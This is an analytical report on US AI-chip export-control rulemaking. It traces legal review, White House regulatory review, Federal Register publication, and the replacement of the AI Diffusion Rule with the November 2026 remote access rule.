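The closest precedents involve encryption. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, including its source code, the text that programmers write. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed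 its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce had told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a license to export some of the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts must also consider what the code does when run, and that national security interests can outweigh the interest in sharing it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the regulations were valid.

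It is uncertain how far the First Amendment protects model weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how a method works, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. This makes weights seem more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers exchange weights to study models, and a court might regard publishing them as part of a scientific discussion. The case for protection would be strongest if BIS stopped someone from publishing weights, and weakest if it stopped a company from secretly selling them to a foreign army.

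BIS took the legally safer course by leaving open models uncontrolled, so developers could still publish them. The control also wouldn't have affected the most common way foreigners use a closed model, which is to send it questions over the internet. BIS has traditionally not treated such use as an export of the software, because the user receives answers and the weights stay on the server.

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in the remote access rule before any court decided whether the control was lawful. If BIS tries to impose a similar control, its lawyers will have the same encryption cases to work with.

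### How much time legal review takes

No public record shows when the lawyers receive a draft or finish reviewing it, but the total time a rule took sets an upper limit on its legal review. For the H200 rule, that limit is about five weeks, unless work had started before the President announced the policy. For the much more ambitious October 2022 rule, it is roughly six months. Lawyers can evidently work quickly, at least when senior officials want a rule.

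Lawyers probably cause longer delays when their answer changes the rule's design. For remote access, the simplest rule would require a license to rent computing power to a Chinese company. If the lawyers say that the Export Control Reform Act doesn't clearly allow this, the drafters have to attach the control to the chip instead. They then need to decide what an exporter has to know, which data centers to count together and what happens when a customer changes. Technical staff have to choose a threshold, and other departments have to read the new text, so legal advice that takes a week could create months of work.

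BIS officials were discussing Chinese companies' rental of chips by June 2023, and the remote access rule came out 41 months later, in November 2026. The question of legal authority is not a good explanation for most of that time, because a legal route was available well before the rule came out. Controls based on end use already existed in 2023, and ECRA had defined a change of use as a transfer since 2018. BIS had also used chip licensing to ask about remote users in the H200 rule. A change of administration and disagreements about policy seem at least as likely to explain the wait.

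Less careful review can also cause delays. One more sentence in the May 2025 press release could have prevented the year of doubt about chips for companies headquartered in China. The failure to notify Congress was just as avoidable, because agencies report rules under the Congressional Review Act on a standard form.

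## White House review and publication in the Federal Register

After the lawyers and the other departments have reviewed a draft, BIS sends it to OIRA if the rule counts as significant, and normally can't publish it until OIRA has finished. The review has a deadline, but OIRA's public log shows that review times vary widely. OIRA had the main October 2023 chip rule for a week at most, but took 115 days to clear a later rule that corrected and clarified it.

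### Why export rules go to OIRA

The Paperwork Reduction Act created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011). OIRA's current power to review rules comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993). The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defense goods, so OIRA can review chip rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

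The State Department's rules on exporting weapons do seem to fall within the exemption, but OIRA reviews at least some of them anyway. Its list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, included one such rule on December 4, 2026.

OIRA may review only significant rules. Under the 1993 order, a rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of it
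- seriously conflict with what another agency is doing
- materially change the budgetary effects of benefits, fees or loans
- raise new legal or policy issues

The last of these is broad enough to cover almost any new kind of chip control. The Federal Register lists the October 2022 rule (BIS, 2022) as "Other Significant", a category for rules that matter for some reason other than a large economic effect. BIS therefore did not have to do the fuller analysis that the order requires for rules with economic effects above $100 million. The classification is hard to reconcile with the size of the market, since American companies were selling China far more than $100 million of chips and chipmaking tools a year.

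Some important chip rules aren't classified as significant. A December 2024 rule (BIS 2024) controlled the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and created new foreign direct product rules. It ran to 41 pages but is categorized as "Substantive, Nonsignificant". The memory controls were new, though perhaps foreign direct product rules no longer seemed new by then. The January 2025 rule on due diligence by chip factories (BIS 2025) has the same label.

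Only rules classified as significant need OIRA's clearance. BIS first classifies its planned rules in a list that it sends to OIRA. OIRA then has ten working days to reclassify anything on the list. It can also waive its review of a significant rule.

### How a review works

For a significant rule, the review usually goes like this:

1. BIS submits the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits.
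2. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and to advisers in the White House.
3. The reviewers send back comments, which OIRA passes on to BIS.
4. BIS changes the text or defends it, and the reviewers may look at it again.
5. OIRA clears the draft or returns it with a written explanation, unless BIS withdraws it first, as it did with a draft chip rule in March 2026.

If OIRA can't settle a disagreement, including one left over from the earlier consultation, the President decides it, or the Vice President does at the President's request. Only the head of the budget office, the head of the department that wrote the rule, or another agency head with a significant interest can ask for this. The Vice President then has 60 days to develop recommendations.

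The order sets these time limits:

| Situation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A notice that comes before a proposed rule | 10 working days |
| An ordinary rule | 90 days |
| A rule whose supporting information OIRA has already reviewed, if nothing material has changed | 45 days |
| Extension approved by the head of the budget office | Up to 30 more days, once |
| Extension requested by the head of the agency | No limit |

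The agency head can ask to extend OIRA's deadline by any length of time, and a Commerce Secretary would probably do so if the White House wanted more time. Without an extension, the agency may publish the rule once the deadline passes, even if OIRA has not returned the draft. Exporters can't sue over a missed deadline, because the order gives them no right to do so.

The limits also don't prevent quick action. In an emergency, the agency only has to notify OIRA as soon as possible and supply the usual documents as far as practicable.

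### What OIRA's log shows

The table gives the dates for several BIS drafts. Where the exact date isn't known, it gives a range from the date of the last copy of the log that lists the draft to the date of the first later copy that doesn't.

| Draft | Reached OIRA | What happened | Days at OIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main October 2023 chip rule | October 10, 2023 | BIS released it on October 17 | 7 at most |
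| Corrections to the October 2023 rules | November 27, 2023 | OIRA finished on March 21, 2024 | 115 |
| Sanctions on Sudan | March 19, 2026 | Pending on July 19, gone by December 4 | 122 to 260 |
| "Critical Technologies Controls" | June 4, 2026 | Pending on July 19, gone by December 4 | 45 to 183 |
| Revised space controls | June 15, 2026 | Pending on July 19, gone by December 4 | 34 to 172 |
| Lithium isotope equipment | September 14, 2026 | Still pending on December 4 | 81 so far |

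Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sends Final Version of Oct. 7 Chip Rule for Interagency Review* (2023) gives the date for the first rule, and its *BIS Completes Interagency Review for Chip Export Control Corrections Rule* gives the dates for the corrections. The corrections exceeded the 90-day limit by 25 days, which a single 30-day extension would have covered. The Sudan rule had passed the 120-day total by July 19, so it either needed an open-ended extension from the Commerce Secretary or missed the deadline without one.

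The July 19 copy of OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed four BIS drafts, including "Critical Technologies Controls". By December 4 that draft was no longer pending, so either OIRA had finished with it or BIS had withdrawn it, but the list doesn't show which.

It is also unclear what the draft would have controlled. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) found that the government's regulatory agenda described it only as changes based on section 1758, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. Those changes could cover anything from quantum computers to biotechnology.

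Some entries contain even less detail. In March 2026, BIS sent OIRA a rule called "Revisions to the EAR". Its entire summary was that BIS "amends the Export Administration Regulations", as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EAR Revision Final Rule to OMB* (2026) complained. This was probably the Sudan rule under an earlier title, because both entries have the same arrival date.

The descriptions of rules under review can also be wrong. When BIS sent the corrections rule to OMB in November 2023, the agenda still described it as a response to comments on the October 2022 rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Semiconductor Final Rule to OMB* (2023). BIS had published its responses a month earlier. OIRA also announced the corrections as a final rule, but BIS eventually issued them as an interim final rule.

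A vague title helps BIS because the log is public and can warn buyers about a new control. On October 12, 2023, five days before BIS released the updated chip rule, Export Compliance Daily reported that the rule had reached OIRA. Chinese buyers could see that changes were close, but not what the new thresholds were. A three-month review would have given them much longer to place orders, so BIS has a good reason to ask for a quick review when tightening a control.

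Neither the July 19 copy of the log nor an earlier one that OIRA posted on May 21 lists a BIS draft with a title about chips or data centers. If the remote access rule went to OIRA under a recognizable title, it must have arrived after July 19, at most 120 days before BIS released it on November 16.

### What makes a review slow

Curtis Copeland studied OIRA's delays in 2013 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on government procedure. He found that reviews averaged about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, but 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Agency officials told him that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. They also blamed a smaller OIRA staff and more extensive coordination between agencies.

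Copeland studied rules from across the government, and BIS's rules may be different. Few voters follow export controls, for example, so an election probably matters less for most BIS rules. But trade talks with China could have a similar effect, since the White House may not want to publish a new control just before a meeting.

OIRA's workload seems to have grown. *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 63 pending reviews in a copy apparently from mid-2025 and 187 on December 4, 2026. The later list includes independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the 1993 order left out, but they account for only about 30 of the 187. The rest of the increase could come from more submissions, slower reviews or both. On the later list, more than 40 reviews had been pending for over 90 days, and the oldest, of a Social Security rule, for 504 days.

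OIRA took a week to review the October 2023 chip rule but almost four months to review its corrections. This was probably because senior officials wanted the chip rule out, while nobody was in a hurry for the corrections. Other departments had also had a chance to settle their objections to the chip rule before OIRA received it. Workload can't explain the difference, since OIRA received the two only seven weeks apart, and the chip rule was much harder to review.

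The public comment period may also have slowed the corrections. BIS accepted comments on the October 2023 rules until January 17, 2024, 51 days after it sent the corrections to OIRA. According to GAO, the published corrections answered some of those comments. BIS could have used only comments that arrived early, but it may also have kept revising the draft while OIRA had it, in which case some of the 115 days were spent on drafting.

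BIS can correct a simpler mistake much faster. On October 17, 2023, it published a rule on what two South Korean chipmakers could receive at their Chinese factories, but left out two amendments. It published them 22 days later, on November 8, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security 2023*. The corrections to the chip rules came 162 days after the original text was published, and exporters had to work with the uncorrected version until then.

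Even a slow OIRA review can be a small part of the total time. BIS published an interim final rule on space technology on October 23, 2024, but its follow-up didn't reach OIRA until June 15, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The gap before OIRA's review was 600 days. When President Clinton signed the order in 1993, he also told agencies to simplify their own procedures, because many required numerous internal clearances before a rule reached OIRA. One agency needed an 18-foot flow chart to describe its process.

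### From clearance to print

Once OIRA has cleared a rule, an official signs it and BIS sends it to the Office of the Federal Register. The office files the document and puts it on public inspection, where anyone can read it before publication. Documents on the regular schedule are posted at 8:45 a.m. for publication the next day, according to the Federal Register's *05/28/2026 Public Inspection Issue* (2026). An agency can also arrange a "special filing" at another time, often several days before publication.

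For the main chip rules, publication took about a week or less:

| Rule | BIS released it | Federal Register published it | Days between | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | October 7, 2022 | October 13, 2022 | 6 | In stages, October 7 to 21 |
| October 2023 rules | October 17, 2023 | October 25, 2023 | 8 | Mostly November 17 |
| December 2024 memory rule | December 2, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 3 | December 2 |
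| Remote access rule | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 | November 19 |

BIS also seems to wait little before releasing a rule. Its docket numbers appear to begin with a date. The October 2022 rule is numbered 220930-0204, which suggests September 30, a week before BIS released it. The main October 2023 chip rule is numbered 231013-0248 (BIS 2023), which suggests October 13, four days before release. The less urgent corrections rule came out on April 4, 2024, two weeks after OIRA finished reviewing it.

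Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect before the Federal Register printed it. This is legal because, under federal law, filing a document for public inspection generally counts as notice to the people it affects. According to BIS, the controls on chipmaking equipment began on October 7, those on support by Americans on October 12, and those on chips and supercomputers on October 21. Buyers therefore had two weeks to get chips after seeing the rule, but no time to get the equipment.

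BIS can also count the effective date from public inspection, as it did for the October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules* (2023) reports that most of that rule would take effect 30 days after it went on display. The Federal Register put it on display on October 18, so the date was November 17. This gave companies a month to prepare, but Chinese buyers could use the same month to place orders. BIS can restrict particular suppliers sooner by sending them an "is informed" letter.

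An agency can still withdraw a rule after the Federal Register has put it on public inspection. The Agriculture Department asked to do this in May 2026 with a rule on poultry farming. The text stayed up until the end of the next day, with a note about the withdrawal.

### Time to comply

A rule can take effect before companies have to follow all of it. With the October 2022 rule, BIS issued a temporary general license that let companies continue some manufacturing in China for customers elsewhere until April 7, 2023. Comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on May 15, 2025, which was also the compliance date for most of its requirements, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS therefore could not have answered all the comments by that date. The remaining requirements had a compliance date of January 15, 2026.

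BIS arranged the dates better for an August 2022 control on software for designing advanced transistors. It published the rule on August 15, took comments until September 14, and delayed the control until October 14. This gave BIS a month to read the comments and fix any serious problem before companies needed licenses, but it also gave foreign buyers two months to get the software before the control took effect.

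The Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait for major rules probably seldom affects BIS. "Major" is a separate category from "significant". GAO's database entry *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* lists a 2016 BIS rule as "Non-Major" but gives its priority as "Significant/Substantive". None of the four BIS drafts on OIRA's July 2026 list was economically significant. If a chip rule counted as major, a risk of stockpiling would be a natural reason for BIS to skip the wait.

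### Comments and the next rule

BIS took months to answer the comments on its main chip rules:

| Rule | Comment deadline, after extensions | Comments recorded | BIS's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | January 31, 2023 | 49 | October 2023 |
| Main October 2023 chip rule | January 17, 2024 | 41 | Some in April 2024 |

BIS extended both comment deadlines, partly so that companies could attend its briefings on the rules before commenting, but this delayed its responses. BIS's original target for finalizing the October 2022 rule was March 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Includes Plans to Finalize New China Chip Controls* (2023). That would have left at most two months after the comment deadline to read the comments, revise the rule, and get it through the other departments and OIRA, but these steps took 259 days.

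One person could read 49 comments in a week or two, so their number doesn't explain the delay. But some were long and technical, and each change that BIS accepted had to fit with the rest of the EAR. BIS was also using the new rules to close the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800. Unless it issued simple corrections separately, it couldn't publish them until it had decided where to put the new thresholds, which was much harder.

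BIS issued the 2024 corrections as a separate rule. According to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), the rule revised and clarified both October 2023 rules and took effect on April 4, and BIS then took comments on the corrections until April 29. A company that pointed out a drafting error in November 2022 might have waited 11 months for an answer, then more than five months for a correction if the answer contained a new mistake.

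BIS sometimes makes an interim rule final. In 2022 it finalized an October 2021 rule on cybersecurity tools after changing a license exception in response to comments. But the spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rulemaking that began with the October 2022 chip rule, two and a half years after that rule took effect.

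## Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025 Commerce promised to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS took 555 days, until November 19, 2026, to publish the rule that did most of this. It published no draft in that time, so this history relies on officials' remarks, the government's regulatory agenda, press reports and a few legal documents. These sources show several attempts at a replacement, with quite different aims.

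### What the AI Diffusion Rule did

Before 2025, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it for countries the United States trusted. Freifeld described the resulting three tiers for Reuters in March 2026: allies could receive unlimited chips, much of the world a limited number, and countries of concern none.

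The 18 allies in the top tier included Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers in the middle tier had three ways to get chips:

- A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year without a license. That is about 1,700 high-end chips.
- For more than that, the exporter needed a license, and the chips counted toward a national quota of 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 chips.
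- A data center company could ask BIS to approve it as a "validated end user" and then build outside the quota. In return it had to meet security standards and limit where it put its chips. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put at most 7% in any one middle-tier country.

The AI Diffusion Rule put Malaysia in the middle tier, so the Malaysian data center that wants Nvidia H200s could have bought 1,500 of them in a year without a license. The exporter would have needed a license to sell it 10,000, and that order would have used up a fifth of Malaysia's quota. A Japanese company building in Japan could have ordered either number without using any quota.

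Under the older controls, a Chinese company could smuggle chips out of Malaysia through a middleman or rent them there. The quotas would have limited how many chips were available to smuggle or rent. But BIS also treated many friendly countries as risks, placing most European Union members in the middle tier along with Israel, India and Switzerland. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners protested.

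The rule was also hard to undo. It filled 41 pages of the Federal Register and amended ten parts of the EAR, according to BIS's official record of the rule. Besides setting the quotas and the control on model weights, it added license exceptions, widened the foreign direct product rule, and moved some existing requirements to new sections.

### Preparation and timing

No public document shows when work on the rule began. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls it "the product of a broad interagency process", which rules out a last-minute improvisation but gives no dates. The docket number starts with 250107, which suggests that BIS had a finished text by January 7, 2025, six days before release. The validated end-user program for data centers, which BIS expanded in the rule, was only a few months old. Freifeld writes that the rule capped a four-year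 effort to limit China's access to chips, but that period covers the whole policy, not just the drafting of this rule. It seems most likely that drafting took some months, though the evidence is thin.

BIS announced the rule on January 13 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a week before the change of administration. The timing is understandable because the new administration could have dropped a draft without explaining itself, but someone would have to act to remove a rule that was already in the EAR.

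BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Companies needed this time, but the May 15 deadline fell nearly four months into the next presidency. Opponents could therefore lobby against the rule before anyone had to comply with it, and the new officials could abandon it without disrupting any established practice.

Gibson Dunn had expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under Trump, and advised companies to prepare. The new officials rejected the quotas but later returned to one of those concerns, Chinese companies using chips in other countries.

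### The May 2025 announcement

Two days before the compliance deadline, Commerce issued a press release that called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as quoted by GAO, and announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce them. Commerce could not clear a rescission through six departments and OIRA in two days, so a press release was the only quick option left. But it had known about the deadline since January and could have published a short rule to postpone it. BIS did something similar in November 2025, when it suspended a different control for a year.

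GAO found that Commerce had described its action differently in two versions of the press release. Commerce "initiated" a rescission in the PDF, dated May 12, and "announced" one on the web page, dated May 13. It later told GAO that it had meant the start of a rulemaking.

The comment period on the old rule still had two days left when Commerce disowned it. The Federal Register lists 67 comments. BIS kept the rule's entry in the regulatory agenda but retitled it "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

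### What exporters had to follow in the meantime

In December 2025, the text of the EAR required a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, but Commerce had said it would not punish anyone for ignoring this requirement. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* covers a June 2025 meeting of a BIS advisory committee, where a main topic was whether exporters could rely on that assurance.

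Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said the government should either fix the rules or leave them alone, and that she would advise clients to comply with them as published. She pointed out that senior officials were promising tougher penalties and had considered giving BIS longer to bring cases. She didn't want a client to have to argue later that a website notice had excused it from a rule in the Federal Register.

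This advice was safe but hard to follow. An exporter who took it would have had to ask BIS for a license under a rule that BIS had disowned. BIS was also slow to decide even ordinary applications. A trade lawyer from Microsoft told the same meeting that licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months.

Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, described a different problem. Some companies had heard that they could still use the license exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule, even though its worldwide license requirement wasn't being enforced. The exceptions were still useful because older controls required licenses for exports to a few dozen countries, and an exporter might use a new exception to avoid an old requirement. It was probably allowed to do so, since the exceptions were still in the EAR, but it couldn't know how long they would stay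 there.

This was the position for each main group of provisions:

| Provision | In the EAR until November 2026? | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement and quotas for chips | Yes | BIS did not enforce them |
| License requirement for model weights | Yes | BIS did not enforce it |
| New license exceptions | Yes | Some companies heard that they could use them |
| October 2022 and October 2023 chip controls | Yes, as amended | Still applied, though some companies were unsure |
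| License requirement for companies with headquarters in China | Yes, but in a new section for the more powerful chips | BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied |

BIS also issued new guidance in May 2025, including a warning that Chinese companies had probably developed certain advanced chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, in violation of US controls. A company could break the law if it took "any action with respect to" those chips. Woolf said his members couldn't tell what "with respect to" covered, and that many companies selling uncontrolled goods had no way of knowing whether one of these chips was involved. An official at the meeting said BIS was working on answers to common questions.

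### The replacements that never appeared

That official was Tim Mooney, acting director of the Regulatory Policy Division, which drafts BIS's rules. He said a rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule was already in its second round of clearance. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS had not yet decided whether it needed new provisions to "fill that void". Mooney expected the security concerns behind the old rule to remain, but a lot of people were still discussing the scope of a new one.

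Neither rule came out that summer. In September the government published a regulatory agenda that listed both, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. The rescission was at the final rule stage. The replacement was a framework for the "Secure Sharing" of advanced AI with trusted partners in other countries, and BIS hoped to issue it in August, which had already passed.

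The agenda listed the replacement as a proposed rule, which is odd because BIS usually avoids public drafts of chip controls for fear of stockpiling. A draft could still have prompted stockpiling in this case. Nobody was enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so any new limit would have tightened controls in practice, even though a replacement would have loosened them on paper.

In January 2026, Commerce told GAO that it had not taken the steps needed to rescind and replace the rule. This seems to conflict with Mooney's remark seven months earlier about a second round of clearance. Commerce probably meant formal steps, such as publication. If so, a draft rescission had existed since at least June 2025, and officials had either decided against publishing it or not yet made a decision.

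The next attempt was the draft that reached OIRA on February 26, 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". Reuters saw a document describing what officials were considering, and Freifeld reported two of the conditions:

- For up to 100,000 chips, a foreign company would need to provide assurances from its government to the US government.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

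The draft would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government. Commerce was again considering worldwide licensing, nine months after rejecting a rule that required it. But under the draft, the government would have charged a price for chips instead of limiting their number. A single order of 200,000 chips is four times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule had given a typical middle-tier country.

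The administration had already made deals in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States when they obtained American chips. Commerce posted on X on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize that approach, and that it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, fifteen days after it reached OIRA. A US official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration about how to lead the world in AI while dealing with national security concerns. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to pushback from the American AI industry. Both explanations could be true, since companies that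 oppose a draft rule usually look for officials who agree with them.

Some officials may also have preferred to have no rule. If BIS publishes conditions, a country that meets them can expect its chips, but without published conditions the government can bargain with each country separately, as it did in the Gulf. None of the reports gives this as a reason for the withdrawal, but it would help explain why an administration that liked these deals didn't hurry to write them into the EAR.

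### A narrower rule

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming the license requirement for companies headquartered in China. The requirement also covers their subsidiaries in any country. For example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia can't buy H200s for its data center without a license.

The guidance did little to stop an independent Malaysian data center from renting its chips to the same Chinese company. Officials took up this problem next. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group had been working on a rule in recent weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, the rule would target remote access through Thailand and Singapore, and Commerce might share it with trade groups as early as September.

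The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was close to completion by November, citing two people familiar with the process. If the small group began in July or early August, the rule took about four months to reach publication. By June 2023, BIS officials had already discussed Chinese companies renting chips, and the group may have used earlier drafts. Still, for most of the 18 months, officials seem to have either worked on replacements they later abandoned or done nothing that left a public record.

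### The dispute over Megaspeed

A few days before BIS released the rule, a separate dispute about export controls became public, over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that advertises its partnership with Nvidia. Chinese firms have gained access to Nvidia's chips through companies like Megaspeed, the Associated Press reported (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Megaspeed had also been accused of illegally shipping advanced chips into China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of this, and in November 2026 that it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously".

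Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, and the company's ties to Megaspeed were a prominent factor. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He said State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had agreed, but Commerce "has the pen", and only Commerce could explain its internal processes.

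Blacklisting Megaspeed meant adding it to the Entity List. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Bessent's view that only Commerce had the power to act. That is true of the last step, because BIS, which is part of Commerce, has to publish each addition as a rule. Under the EAR, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury first votes on the addition. Commerce chairs the committee, but a majority is enough to approve. If Bessent described the departments' views correctly, they may have had the votes and still been unable to get Megaspeed listed.

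Commerce did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Catalini and Rugaber also cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted greater limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. Bessent has an interest in blaming another department. He also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. That is puzzling, because BIS's January 2026 rule, which followed Trump's own announcement, lets approved Chinese customers buy the newer H200.

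Listing Megaspeed would have restricted exports to one company without changing any general control on chips. The remote access rule applies to every data center that serves large Chinese customers, and BIS could have issued it without mentioning Megaspeed, though the rule does affect the company indirectly because exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore unless the buyer has an American parent. So Bessent's complaint is direct evidence about the delay in listing Megaspeed, but not about why replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months.

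### The rule of November 2026

BIS's press release for the remote access rule is dated Sunday, November 15, two days after Bessent's complaint. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal can't have prompted the rule, because the small group was already at work in August, and three days would not have been enough to write it. But it may have hurried the release, and The Information noted that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

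The published rule went further than the August report had suggested, adding license requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as well as Thailand and Singapore. Morrison Foerster's lawyers wrote that some of the changes were generally anticipated but others were not. If Commerce did consult trade groups in September, it probably didn't show them everything.

The rule also finally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the way it did so helps explain why a simple deletion might not have worked. BIS removed the control on model weights and several license exceptions, and restored the earlier license requirements for chips going to countries where they had applied before 2025. But it kept the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Companies that had gone on using the manufacturing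 exception could therefore continue to do so.

BIS also limited an allowance for foreign-made products, which normally fall outside the EAR if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Under the remote access rule, an exporter can't use this allowance if it knows that the chips will go to a data center covered by the new control, so putting an American chip in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control.

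The four schemes were quite different:

| Scheme | Where exporters would need a license | Main condition for large orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Worldwide, with exceptions for allies | National quotas or BIS's approval of the operator | BIS never enforced it and rescinded most of it |
| "Secure Sharing" framework (September 2025 agenda) | Not public | Not public | BIS did not publish it |
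| "AI Action Plan Implementation" (February 2026) | Worldwide | Government assurances, security guarantees or investment in the United States | Commerce withdrew it after 15 days |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | The pre-2025 countries, five more countries, and any data center renting large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries | A license | In force since November 19, 2026 |

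For some buyers, the last of these is stricter than the first. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a small Malaysian company with no American parent could have bought 1,500 H200s a year without a license, but now it apparently needs a license for any number. A Polish company, however, no longer faces a quota and can buy as many as it likes, as long as it doesn't rent too much computing power to the wrong customers. BIS ended up requiring licenses for a few countries where it saw a risk of diversion, instead of setting quotas for most of the world.

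### Who wrote it

The BIS press release credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although Commerce usually drafts such rules and other departments comment on them.

That doesn't fit easily with The Information's report that Commerce was finalizing the rule in November. Treasury and the National Security Council may have decided what the rule should do and written a first draft, which BIS staff then turned into amendments to the EAR. The text would be difficult to write without BIS staff because it has to fit with existing definitions, classification numbers and foreign direct product rules that even BIS's drafters have sometimes gotten wrong. But this division of work is a guess, and the press release doesn't mention it.

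The phrase "at the direction of" is also odd, because ECRA gives Treasury no power to direct a Commerce rule. The President has that power, and the National Security Council's staff work for him, so the instruction presumably came from the White House.

BIS did not explain why it named the rule's authors. Commerce may have wanted to share the credit for a rule Congress had been asking for. It may also have wanted to distance itself from a rule it would not have written, or to answer Bessent by pointing out that his own department had drafted it. Only the timing supports the last explanation.

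The tracking numbers that the government gives each rulemaking are further evidence that the remote access rule began outside BIS's earlier rescission project. The rescission on BIS's 2025 agenda used the AI Diffusion Rule's number, 0694-AJ90, while the remote access rule is 0694-AK50. Someone evidently started a new rulemaking and included the rescission in it, instead of finishing the one that Mooney had hoped to publish "fairly soon".

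### Explanations for the 18 months

One explanation is that too many decisions had to go through Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, who took office in March 2025. Mooney said BIS had published few rules before then because senior officials were working out their priorities, and staff were only starting to get guidance from Kessler in June. Mooney also mentioned "a lot more new processes" for getting things cleared. Later reports that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every license application himself are consistent with this explanation, although they concern licenses, not rules.

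The other rules that Mooney discussed also ran late. He hoped to publish a rule in the summer of 2025 that would simplify an exception for allied countries, and two rules on space technology soon after the meeting, but the revised space controls didn't reach OIRA until a year later. This suggests a general bottleneck, made worse by the loss of experienced staff.

But Kessler was also in charge when BIS issued the H200 rule, about five weeks after the President announced the policy. The February 2026 replacement did get from BIS to OIRA, where Commerce withdrew it. A bottleneck at BIS can explain much of the wait in 2025, but not the withdrawal.

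Disagreement over policy explains more of the delay. In June 2025 officials were still debating what the replacement should cover, and nine months later Commerce withdrew a draft while other departments were reviewing it. The schemes they considered also had different purposes. An official who wanted to sell as many American chips as possible abroad, in exchange for investment, had little reason to support a control on data centers in Malaysia. An official who mainly worried about China would have seen risks in selling 200,000 chips to a single buyer.

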